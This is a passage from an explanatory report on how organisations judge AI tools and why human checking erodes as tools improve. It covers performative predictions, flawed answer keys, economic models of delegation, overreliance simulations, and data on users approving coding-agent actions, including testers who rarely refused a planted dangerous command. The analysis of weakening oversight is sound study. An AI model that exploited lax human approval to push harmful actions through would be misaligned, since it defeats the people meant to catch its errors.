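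The trial provides less exact evidence about letting the AI decide alone, because the AI would approve some applicants whom every officer refused, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues can only calculate a best and a worst case, and the gap between them grows with the number of such applicants. A lender with good evidence for AI-assisted decisions may therefore have much weaker evidence for automating them.

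### Predictions that change the outcome

A tool's output can also change the result that people later use to judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, give two examples. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it, which makes the prediction look right. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the prediction turns out wrong.

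An insurer could easily create a prediction that causes its own confirmation. Suppose its AI assistant marks some claims as doubtful, handlers respond by demanding extra documents, and some honest claimants give up. If the insurer counts every withdrawn claim as a dubious one that it stopped, the assistant's record improves each time an honest claimant gives up.

Retraining the tool on recent data doesn't necessarily help. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain mathematical conditions, including that the data don't change too much when the model changes. But a different model might do better once people used it, because its use would produce different data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the situation to an echo chamber,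 in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

A medical model can do harm while its measured performance improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to reduce the side effects of radiotherapy by giving it to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most. Those patients now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, and the model distinguishes long survivors from short ones at least as well as before.

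Conversely, a useful model can come to look less accurate because people act on its predictions successfully. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, many of the predicted heart attacks never occur. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model whose predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, so it was not useful for choosing treatment. An organisation that wants to know whether a tool helps has to compare outcomes with and without it, as in the lending trial.

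Missing outcomes and performative predictions can reinforce each other. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that hospitals use to decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospitals withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, and without it these patients may do even worse. If ECMO machines improve enough to save them, nobody will notice, because these patients no longer receive the treatment.

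### When the answer key is doubtful

Every accuracy figure compares a tool's output with answers that somebody treated as correct. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied what happens when a hospital examines those answers. Over 11 months in 2019, they observed radiologists with management roles evaluate five AI tools at a large American hospital. The researchers sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

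The managers first looked at the tools' published scores. For most tools, the score was the AUC, which measures how well a tool separates, for example, malignant from benign images. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The scores were high, so the hospital tried the tools on its own cases. All five performed worse than hoped. The brain tumour tool, for example, included part of a patient's scalp in the area it marked as tumour.

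| Tool | Developers' reported score | Developers' source of correct answers | After the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, by region | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist revised | Moved forward |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists' assessments | Moved forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, by disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Moved forward |
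| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Future unclear |
| Breast cancer, ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy results, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | Future unclear |

As the managers looked for explanations, they came to doubt the answer keys, including their own. Radiologists often disagree about the same image and may never learn who was right. If a patient doesn't come back, the diagnosis may have been correct, the patient may have recovered despite a mistake, or the patient may have got worse and gone elsewhere. There is no single agreed standard for measuring a child's bone age or outlining a brain tumour. One manager admitted she had no idea how good the experts were.

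The disappointing pilots don't prove that the tools were worse than the radiologists. For the two breast cancer tools, the developers had used stronger evidence than the hospital, which relied mostly on one radiologist's judgement. A manager said both the mammogram tool and the radiologist had been wrong in many cases. The pilots did show that a high published score wasn't enough to predict how a tool would perform on the hospital's own patients and by the hospital's own standards.

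A tool could still be a reasonable choice when the evidence for it was doubtful. The existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that, in one manager's words, "almost anything would be an improvement". The chest tool would only move urgent cases up the queue, and radiologists would still make every diagnosis, so the managers could accept some false alarms as long as it didn't miss urgent cases.

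Errors in an answer key can also reward the wrong tool. If 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, a tool that is always right will score 90 per cent, while one that copies the key's mistakes can score 100. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a test of AI models on tasks from regulated businesses, contains a small example. The answer key listed a company as meeting certain legal thresholds when its figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for the right answer, and a third appeared perfect because its answer matched the key's error. Every automatic check passed, and the error was noticed only because a result looked implausible.

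### New versions and new uses

A track record is evidence about only one version of a tool doing one job. A new version may make fewer mistakes overall but make them in different places. Suppose the insurer's old assistant was excellent on water damage and poor on theft, and its replacement is the other way round. Handlers who had learned to check theft claims and accept the assistant's work on water damage would now be checking the wrong claims. At the time of the hospital study, American regulators approved a "frozen" version of each tool, and any improvement needed new approval.

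The insurer can test the new version on the 200 claims its staff have already checked and compare the answers within a day. D'Amour points out that this works for an AI system alone, but not for a person with AI assistance, because nobody can go back and observe how a handler would have responded to different advice. The old claims also can't show how using the new version will change future claims.

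A track record can be a less reliable guide when a tool is put to a new use, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 1 per cent of routine claims and 20 per cent of injury claims. If 2 per cent of claims involve injuries, its overall error rate is about 1.4 per cent. If the insurer then uses it for a line of business in which 30 per cent of claims involve injuries, the rate rises to 6.7 per cent. Managers at the hospital had a similar worry about the bone age tool, which its developers had tested only in their own hospital.

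### What a sound record contains

To build a sound record, the insurer would start by checking claims at random, including those that handlers accepted without comment. *Between the Commits* took a similar precaution when it used AI to judge the accuracy of AI responses. A human researcher then reviewed 200 verdicts in which the AI reported a problem and 200 in which it reported none. Reviewing only the reported problems would have revealed false alarms but no missed errors.

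The record would also give results by type of claim, with the number of checks beside each result. If staff split the same number of checks into 100 injury claims and 100 others, and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3 per cent for each group. The bound for injury claims would be down from 53 per cent, but the bound for the others would be looser than before. To estimate the overall error rate, the insurer would then have to weight each group's result by its share of all claims.

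For each check, someone needs to establish the ground truth independently of the tool. A checker could decide the claim from the file before seeing the tool's recommendation, and add later evidence such as a repair invoice or an appeal ruling. If two experienced checkers disagree, the record should show that, and if nobody knows the outcome, it should show "unknown" instead of "correct". Buyers can also ask a vendor how it established the ground truth behind its published scores, as Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*. The tool's own confidence score can't replace independent evidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) argues that an organisation's trust should rest mainly on externally validated evidence.

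Finally, each entry needs the tool's version number, the date and the job it was doing. Without them, the insurer could add 150 clean checks of last year's assistant to 50 of this year's and report a bound of 1.5 per cent, when the 50 checks of the current assistant support a bound of about 6 per cent.

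## Why people check less as a tool improves

A tool's track record is reliable only if people keep checking its work, but a good record gives them a reason to stop. If the hypothetical insurer's assistant is wrong on one claim in ten, a handler who reads the files will soon find something to correct. If it is wrong on one claim in a hundred, each check takes just as long but is a tenth as likely to find an error, and she could read files all day without changing anything.

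### The incentive to look less closely

Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority shows how strong this incentive can be. A boss and her adviser each investigate possible projects. The boss finds out which project is best for her with probability *E*, which she can raise by working harder. The adviser finds out which one he prefers with probability *e*. If the boss knows her best project, she chooses it and gets a benefit of 1. If only the adviser knows his, she approves his choice and gets an average benefit of *a*, which is less than 1 because his interests differ somewhat from hers. If neither knows, they do nothing and she gets nothing.

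The adviser has real authority when he knows and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. To put numbers on this, suppose that investigating costs the boss *E*²/2, so that each further gain in certainty is more expensive than the last. Her expected result is then:

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *a* − *E*²/2

Finding the best project herself gains her 1 − *ae*, because following the adviser would have brought her *ae* on average. She works harder until a little more certainty costs as much as it gains, which happens at:

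*E* = 1 − *ae*

As the adviser gets better, *ae* rises and the boss investigates less. The table uses *a* = 0.9. In the simplest version of the model, this means the adviser's favourite project is also the boss's best nine times in ten, and worth nothing to her otherwise.

| Adviser's chance of knowing (*e*) | Boss's chance of finding out herself (*E*) | Adviser's real authority | Chance that she approves a worthless project | Boss's result after costs |
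|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.87 |

When the adviser's chance of knowing rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the boss's chance falls from 0.55 to 0.145. The adviser's real authority rises from about 0.23 to 0.81, although the boss has the same formal right to overrule him. She approves more than three times as many worthless projects but is much better off. Her result is 0.87, and it would have been 0.78 if she had kept investigating as hard as before.

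The adviser's skill alone isn't enough reason for the boss to stop looking. With *a* = 0.5, a boss whose adviser knows the answer 95 per cent of the time would still investigate hard enough to find the best project herself more than half the time. So a boss who stops looking has to be right about both how much the adviser knows and how closely his aims match hers.

Adding bosses can make it less likely that anyone finds the best project. If two equal partners split the benefit of a project, each gains only half as much from investigating it, and each may hope that the other will do the work. With the costs above and the weaker adviser, the chance that at least one partner finds the best project is about 0.38, compared with 0.55 for a single boss. An insurer that asks two handlers to approve each claim could have the same problem.

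### What the model leaves out

This report applies the model to an AI tool only as an illustration. A human adviser shows more initiative when his boss leaves him alone. The insurer doesn't get that benefit when its handlers stop reading the files, because the assistant won't work any harder.

In the model, an adviser who doesn't know the answer also admits it and recommends doing nothing. But many AI tools produce an answer whether or not they have a sound basis for it. When the tool fails and the handler doesn't check, the result is a wrong decision.

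The boss also knows how good her adviser is, while a handler may have only a rough idea of how good the tool is. The boss bears both the effort of investigating and the consequences of a bad choice. A handler spends her own time on a check, but the insurer or the claimant bears most of the loss from a mistake, so she may stop checking much sooner than her employer would want.

### Withholding authority from a better tool

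If people stop making an effort once a tool is good enough, an employer might choose to leave the decision to them. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model an employer who gives the final say to either a worker or an AI. A worker who won't get to decide has little reason to study the options. An employer who wants the worker's effort may therefore refuse to hand the decision to the AI even when the AI performs better, according to the summary in Espinal Maya's *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026).

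Checking the AI's work makes sense only if the worker can learn something the AI doesn't know. A claims handler who phones the claimant might find out that the burst pipe was in a neighbour's flat. If she only rereads the documents the AI has already processed, the insurer may be paying for effort that adds little.

There is not much evidence on how employers should make this choice. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on AI and the design of work, and only 14 dealt directly with who has the authority to decide.

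### Do better tools make people careless?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment that predates today's models, Dell'Acqua tested how the quality of an AI affects people's effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview. The résumés used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability. Recruiters had to judge applicants on that ability alone, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision against a real test result.

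In one experiment, recruiters were randomly assigned a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and were told which kind they had. Those with the weaker AI spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically than those with the better AI. They also improved over time and made more accurate assessments. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

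Dell'Acqua also offers a simple model of how a better tool could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a claims handler can always find the right answer by reading the file, but only does so when the chance that the assistant is wrong is above 10 per cent. If the assistant is wrong on 30 per cent of claims, she reads every file and makes no mistakes. If a new version is wrong on 8 per cent, she reads nothing and lets all the mistakes through. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, she still reads nothing, but few mistakes get through. Decisions are therefore worst when the tool is just accurate enough for people to stop checking it.

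Real checks are less reliable than this, and the recruiters' results were less dramatic. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters decided correctly about 72 per cent of the time without AI, 75 per cent with the weaker AI and 74 per cent with the better one. On its own, the weaker AI was right 75 per cent of the time and the better one 85 per cent.

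On these figures, recruiters with the better AI can't simply have accepted whatever it recommended, because they would then have scored about 85 per cent. To score 74 per cent, they must have rejected at least 11 recommendations in every hundred, and more of those rejections were wrong than right. Collins concludes that an employer should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay attention.

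Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. It was clearest in a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, and even there it was only just statistically significant. Dell'Acqua also worded his descriptions of the tools differently. He told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". This wording could have affected recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. Collins is more confident in the finding that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort.

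### Economy and complacency

Checking a tool less as it improves can be sensible. It becomes complacency when people assume that all is well and check less than the risk warrants. To tell the two apart, an employer needs to compare the effort a check takes with the harm it is likely to prevent.

Suppose a full check takes £30 of a handler's time, always finds any mistake, and saves the insurer £2,000 when it does. Checking then saves money on any type of claim that the assistant gets wrong more than 1.5 per cent of the time. If it is wrong on 1 per cent of routine claims, 100 checks cost £3,000 and save about £2,000. If it is wrong on 20 per cent of injury claims, 100 checks cost the same and save about £40,000. A handler who checks only the injury claims is therefore economising, while a colleague who checks neither type because the assistant is "nearly always right" is complacent, even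 though the two behave identically on most days.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses count. A wrongly refused claim might cost the insurer very little but leave the claimant without her home, so a handler who skips the check could be saving the insurer money at the claimant's expense.

When people sensibly cut back on checking, they also stop collecting the evidence that justified doing so. If nobody reads routine claims, nobody will notice when the assistant's error rate on them rises from 1 to 5 per cent. At that rate, 100 checks would save £10,000. Occasional checks can therefore be worth more than the mistakes they catch, because the insurer can use them to test whether its assumptions still hold.

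### How users supervise coding agents

Software developers are among those who have worked longest with a tool that keeps improving. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code. Until Anthropic changed the default setting in August 2026, it asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions.

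More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which would mean they supervise differently rather than less.

This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of checking. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group could have been more willing to leave it alone from the start.

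Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An improving tool should need fewer corrections, so the fall doesn't show that staff became careless. More worryingly, when customers built their own software on Claude, some form of human involvement accompanied 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may bring the more complex tasks.

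Newer figures give more reason to doubt that people are attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed. Taken alone, these figures could mean that users sensibly focus on plans, because most individual commands are harmless, while a bad plan can waste an afternoon.

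Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment to see whether they would notice a harmful command. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

The agent did not become safer during the afternoon, so its improvement can't explain that decline. A long run of harmless requests may have made clicking "approve" a habit. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who saw 50 requests may have differed in other ways from those who saw only a few. The testers also had none of their own work to lose. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so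 it had an interest in showing that people are bad at reviewing them.

### Checking a tool one trusts

People who trust a tool more don't always check it less. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. About 37 per cent agreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers, while 67 per cent said they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that checking always falls as trust rises.

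Many of these users seem to check by routine, depending on the kind of output. Some 68 per cent said they always verified facts and 52 per cent said they always verified numbers, but only 37 per cent said the same of creative ideas. Routine checking doesn't require distrust, so a handler could read every injury file and still think highly of the assistant.

Pyae's evidence for this is fairly weak. Most participants were students, and the survey measured trust and checking with one question each. The result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.15 to 0.17. When Pyae removed five people who gave the same answer to every question, the estimate moved to −0.12, which is consistent with a modest tendency to check less as trust rises. People may also overstate how much they check. Anthropic's testers, who were observed directly, did much worse than the survey answers would suggest.

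A second survey, reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), questioned students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The share who used AI for difficult problems rose from about 52 per cent in the first two rounds to 74 per cent in the third, while use for simple problems fell slightly. By the third round, 68 per cent were confident that they could verify the answers, which the researchers describe as a decline. On the hardest test problem, the share of people who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right.

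The rise in AI use was from 11 of 21 people to 17 of 23, not all of them the same people, so chance could easily explain it. There was also no comparison group without AI. The share who used AI to check whether something was correct also rose, from 52 to 70 per cent. If they asked the same chatbot that had produced the answer, they may have felt they were checking more while they verified less, because they had no evidence from outside the tool.

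### When people lose the ability to check

People who rarely do a task may forget how to do it, which makes checking harder as well as less rewarding. Rinta-Kahila's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* describes this happening at an accounting company that had used software for years to track how its clients' assets lost value and to produce reports for tax and other purposes. When the company stopped using the software, its accountants found they could no longer do the work. The company learned of the problem only after a client found errors in the reports, and it had to pay the software's supplier to correct them.

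Partly because the software worked almost flawlessly, staff had stopped checking the reports before they went out and lost track of what the software was doing. They also had little reason to keep up with changes in tax law, because the supplier did that for them. The study covers one company, and the software followed fixed rules instead of using AI. It can't show how often skills decline, but it shows how a company can fail to notice the decline.

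In Aghion and Tirole's terms, lost skill raises the boss's cost of investigating. Suppose it doubles that cost, so that *E* is half of 1 − *ae*. If a bad update then cuts the adviser's chance of knowing from 0.95 back to 0.5, the boss's chance of finding the best project herself is only 0.275, compared with 0.55 before she came to depend on him. She knows she should investigate more, but the cost is now too high.

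Doctors may be vulnerable to the same problem. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without it in the three months after.

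This was an observational study, and the two periods involved different patients. Some of the fall could be due to changes in which patients were examined without AI, or in how busy the doctors were. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI wasn't there. Because the comparison covers only examinations done without AI, it can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

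Longer studies could separate these explanations, but few exist. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that most experiments on AI advice last a single session. The longer ones mostly track how trust and reliance develop, and don't test whether people can still judge cases on their own. Decline in skill may not be inevitable. de Jong cites a study of chess players by Riedl and Bogert, in which some improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it.

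Some skills may not be worth keeping. The accounting manager still thought the software was very useful and blamed his team's complacency for the trouble. But an employer that relies on staff to catch a tool's mistakes needs them to be able to do the work themselves, even if it never plans to stop using the tool.

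## How individual reliance becomes an organisation's default

When one handler at the hypothetical insurer stops reading routine files, only her own work changes. The assistant becomes a default authority once most of her colleagues work the same way and expect it of one another, or once managers build the habit into forms, targets and rules. The habit can spread widely among colleagues before any manager makes a decision about it.

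### How unchecked use spreads

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulated 400 users of an AI tool over 100 rounds. In each round, every user faces a task and either solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies the answer before using it. Users compare these choices by their *utility*, the quality they expect from the result minus the effort it takes. A correct AI answer is worth 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

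| Choice | Expected result | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Solve alone | The user's own chance of success | Solving the task, which costs more if it is hard or the user is less able |
| Accept unchecked | The score the user expects from the AI | Using the AI |
| Verify | The score the user expects from the AI, plus whatever a check would put right | Using the AI, plus checking, which costs more if the task is hard |

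Users usually pick the choice with the highest utility, but not always. The chance that a user picks choice *k* is:

P(*k*) = exp(θ × *U*(*k*)) ÷ [exp(θ × *U*(solve)) + exp(θ × *U*(accept)) + exp(θ × *U*(verify))]

Here *U* is utility, and θ measures how strongly users respond to differences in it. Users choose at random if θ is zero and always take the option that looks best if θ is very large. Biswas mostly uses θ = 10.

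Users also learn how reliable an AI tool is as they use it. Verifying an answer shows them how good it was. If they accept it without checking, they get weaker evidence, which tends to make the tool look better than it is because they miss some of its mistakes.

Social proof is the tendency to treat what other people do as a sign of what is normal. In the model, it makes unchecked acceptance more appealing:

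*U*(accept) + *s* × π

π is the share of a user's contacts who accepted an unchecked answer in the previous round, with influential contacts counting for more. The strength of social proof, *s*, is how much this sways the user.

Suppose the insurer's handlers assign a utility of 0.40 to solving a claim alone, 0.50 to accepting the assistant's answer and 0.55 to verifying it. With θ = 10 and no social proof, 55 per cent verify and 33 per cent accept unchecked. Now suppose all the handlers can see what the others did, and *s* is 0.3. The 33 per cent who accepted add about 0.1 to the utility of accepting, so in the next round 57 per cent accept. This raises the utility of accepting further, and the share who accept rises to 73 per cent, then 82, before settling at about 87. Only about one handler in ten still verifies, although the assistant hasn't improved and nobody's opinion of it has changed.

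Biswas found a similar pattern in the full simulation with a poor AI tool and hard tasks. Social proof cut the share of tasks that users verified from 29.2% to 0.4% and raised the overreliance score from 0.303 to 0.513. The score counts 1 for each wrong answer a user accepts unchecked and 0.5 for each partly correct one, then averages over all tasks. This is broader than the usual meaning of overreliance because it includes bad answers that a sensible user would also have accepted.

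### Sharing experience and copying habits

Colleagues can talk about a tool without leading each other to rely on it too much. Biswas also ran the simulation with social proof switched off, so that users learned from their contacts' results but felt no pull to copy those contacts. Their opinions of the AI converged, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31, whether users had contacts at random or a few users had far more contacts than the rest.

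People who use the same tool on the same kind of task have much the same experiences on average, so pooling those experiences makes enthusiasts less keen and sceptics less wary but leaves average trust unchanged. The result can change if people share opinions instead of experiences and the best-connected people hold unusual opinions. When the best-connected users started out wary of the AI, overreliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272. When they started out trusting it, overall trust rose a little but behaviour hardly changed, because trust was already high enough for most users to accept the AI's answers.

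If the model is right, a screen that ranks the insurer's handlers by how quickly they clear claims is more dangerous than a meeting where they compare the mistakes they found. The screen would mainly show handlers that their colleagues are clicking "accept", whereas the meeting would let them share experience.

Biswas did not fit this theoretical model to data from any workplace. The model assumes that people find unchecked use more appealing when they see others doing it, so it can't be evidence that they do. Biswas presents the results as predictions to test, for example by varying what staff can see of each other's checking and measuring how much they check their own use.

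### Tipping points and lock-in

If copying can push a team into accepting everything, an employer would want to know whether the team can get stuck there. Biswas examines this with a simpler version of the model in which people either accept answers unchecked or take care. The share who accept, *u*, settles where:

*u* = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−θ(*su* − *c*))]

The term *c* is how much more appealing care would be if nobody were accepting the tool's output unchecked. The equation can have more than one stable solution only if θ × *s* is greater than 4. The threshold is 4 because the curve is steepest when half the team accepts unchecked output, and there one extra percentage point of acceptance leads to θ*s*/4 further points. If that figure is less than one, each disturbance dies away and the team always returns to the same level, but if it is more than one, a disturbance can grow.

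For example, if θ = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, the team can settle with either 7 per cent or 93 per cent accepting the tool's output unchecked, depending on where it started. If it starts at 7 per cent and a busy month lowers the appeal of care, *c*, from 0.3 to 0.25, the lower solution disappears and acceptance climbs to about 96 per cent. When the busy month ends and *c* returns to 0.3, acceptance falls only to 93 per cent. Because of this lock-in, or *hysteresis*, the employer has to raise *c* above about 0.34 to restore the old habits.

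The team can settle at more than one level only if θ*s* is above 4 and, with these numbers, *c* is between about 0.26 and 0.34.

Biswas's full simulation showed no lock-in, even though θ*s* reached 6. At every strength of social proof, populations that started with low trust in the AI ended up as overreliant as those that started with high trust, even with θ = 30. Unlike the people in the simpler version, the simulated users differed from one another, acted partly by chance, and found checking more or less appealing as they learned, so they didn't all tip at once, and checking declined smoothly as social proof grew stronger.

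This suggests that people will start checking again if the pressure to copy goes away, but Biswas points out that gradual erosion is also harder to notice. Real organisations can also lose the ability to check in ways the model leaves out. If the insurer's handlers have forgotten how to assess a claim, or managers have cut the team because claims now go through faster, a change in what colleagues see won't restore the old checks.

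### Making checks visible

Biswas then tried three remedies on a population where users could see each other's unchecked use, with *s* = 0.3. The first made checking visible too, so that users found it more appealing when their contacts did it. The second weakened social proof by 40 per cent, and the third cut the burden of checking by three quarters. The loss in the table is the utility users gave up per task compared with the best available choices.

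| Remedy | Overreliance | Tasks verified | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 4% | 0.22 |
| Visible verification | 0.00 | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaker social proof | 0.39 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checking | – | 12% | 0.24 |

Visible verification completely reversed the collapse, but the comparison favoured it because Biswas set its strength at 1.0. At that setting, seeing a contact check the AI's output swayed users more than three times as much as seeing a contact accept it unchecked. At lower strengths, verification reversed only part of the collapse. In a separate analysis of poor AI on hard tasks, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor, so the table is a weak reason to neglect making checks easier.

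The insurer could quite easily make checks visible, for example by showing on each claim who had opened the file. It might not want the result in the table, though. Verifying everything makes sense when the tool is poor and the tasks are hard, but it would waste most of the handlers' day on routine claims that the assistant nearly always gets right.

### Pre-filled answers and ranked lists

Managers can turn a habit of relying on an AI tool into a default by changing the form, without issuing an order. Bader's World Economic Forum article argues plausibly, though without data, that a clear recommendation, a close deadline and the extra work of challenging the system are enough to make people routinely defer to it.

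The experiment with trainee teachers provides some indirect evidence about pre-filled answers. Trainees who made their own judgement before seeing an AI recommendation were less susceptible to misleading advice. A pre-filled form removes that step, because the handler sees "refuse" before she has read anything.

People who start from a finished draft can also miss many of its errors. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Managers who believed an AI tool had written the drafts scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. But nobody in the experiment wrote the documents from scratch, so the score can't show whether starting from a draft made the final version worse.

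A ranked list creates a different difficulty. Suppose a tool gives a recruiter the ten applicants it ranks highest out of 300. She can read all ten applications carefully and reject any of them, but she learns nothing about the 290 that the tool left out. To check the list, she would also need to read some of those, and the software may not show them to her.

### Time targets

A daily target can stop people checking a tool's answers even if they distrust it. Suppose a claims handler works 420 minutes a day and spends one minute on a claim if she accepts the tool's answer unchecked, or ten if she checks the file first. If her target is 100 claims a day, she can check at most 35 of them. If the target rises to 300, she can check at most 13. The higher target alone cuts the share of claims she can check from 35 per cent to about 4 per cent.

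Research on automation has long linked time pressure and heavy workloads to weaker checking, but the effect of a particular target depends on the job. Managers may also raise a target because the tool seems to save time. If some of that time was saved by skipping checks, the new target leaves no time to bring them back.

Even workers under the same target may respond differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who rationally weigh the effort of checking against the trouble that mistakes would cause them, and finds that small differences in their ability to check can lead to very different behaviour. For example, suppose a check takes ten minutes, the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and each mistake that gets through causes the worker four hours of trouble. Without checking, she loses an average of 12 minutes per task, so a ten-minute check saves her time only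 if she can catch more than 83 per cent of mistakes. A worker who catches 85 per cent will therefore check everything, while one who catches 80 per cent will check nothing.

The employer gets much worse results from the worker who doesn't check, even though neither worker is lazy or biased. The calculation also suggests that better training or a clearer display could change some people's behaviour abruptly, by moving them just past the point where checking is worthwhile. Like Biswas's simulation, however, this is a model and not a study of real workers.

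### Mandates to use AI

An employer can also require staff to use AI. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab studied what predicts low-quality AI output, defined as polished-looking work with little substance that others have to fix. Whether the employer mandated or encouraged AI was among the biggest predictors, along with trust within the organisation and how its leaders talked about AI. BetterUp says staff are more likely to hand their thinking over to AI when leaders treat its use as a matter of compliance.

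If the insurer measures how often handlers use the assistant, a handler can meet her target by accepting more of its answers, whether or not they are right. This mechanism is plausible, but BetterUp sells services to employers, and a predictor isn't necessarily a cause. Companies that issue mandates may also have tighter deadlines or less experienced staff.

Organisations seem willing to rely on AI agents that some of their own managers don't trust. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, which the software company SAS commissioned. Nearly 90 per cent said that agents played some part in decisions at their organisation, but only 66 per cent said they trusted such agents. So at least a fifth of respondents don't trust these agents but work somewhere that uses them in decisions. Some of the agents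 may have very minor roles, so the survey is better evidence of how common the practice is than of how much it matters.

### Blame for overriding

Staff may also follow a tool to avoid blame. Suppose the insurer's managers blame a handler three times as much for wrongly overriding the assistant as for wrongly following it. A handler who wants only to avoid blame will then override it only if she thinks it is more than 75 per cent likely to be wrong. If managers blamed both mistakes equally, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

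Suppose she handles 100 claims and correctly judges that the assistant has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong on each. Following it every time would lead to about 70 wrong decisions, while overriding it every time would lead to about 30. But each mistake she made by overriding it would have her name and written explanation attached, whereas the mistakes she made by following it would look like ordinary claims.

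The argument is a plausible and old worry about rules and bureaucracies, but there seems to be no direct evidence for it in AI-assisted work. Bader's article recommends learning from overrides but doesn't test whether this helps. Wiles and colleagues quote a manager who was asked whose fault it is when AI makes a mistake: "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". This supports half of the argument, that people face little blame for following AI, but it is one person's opinion.

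Following a tool doesn't always protect people from blame. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed had to answer to customers for loan decisions the system had made. The insurer could find out whether it blames people unevenly by looking at what happened to handlers after each kind of mistake, including mistakes found only through random checks.

### What executives and supervisors believe

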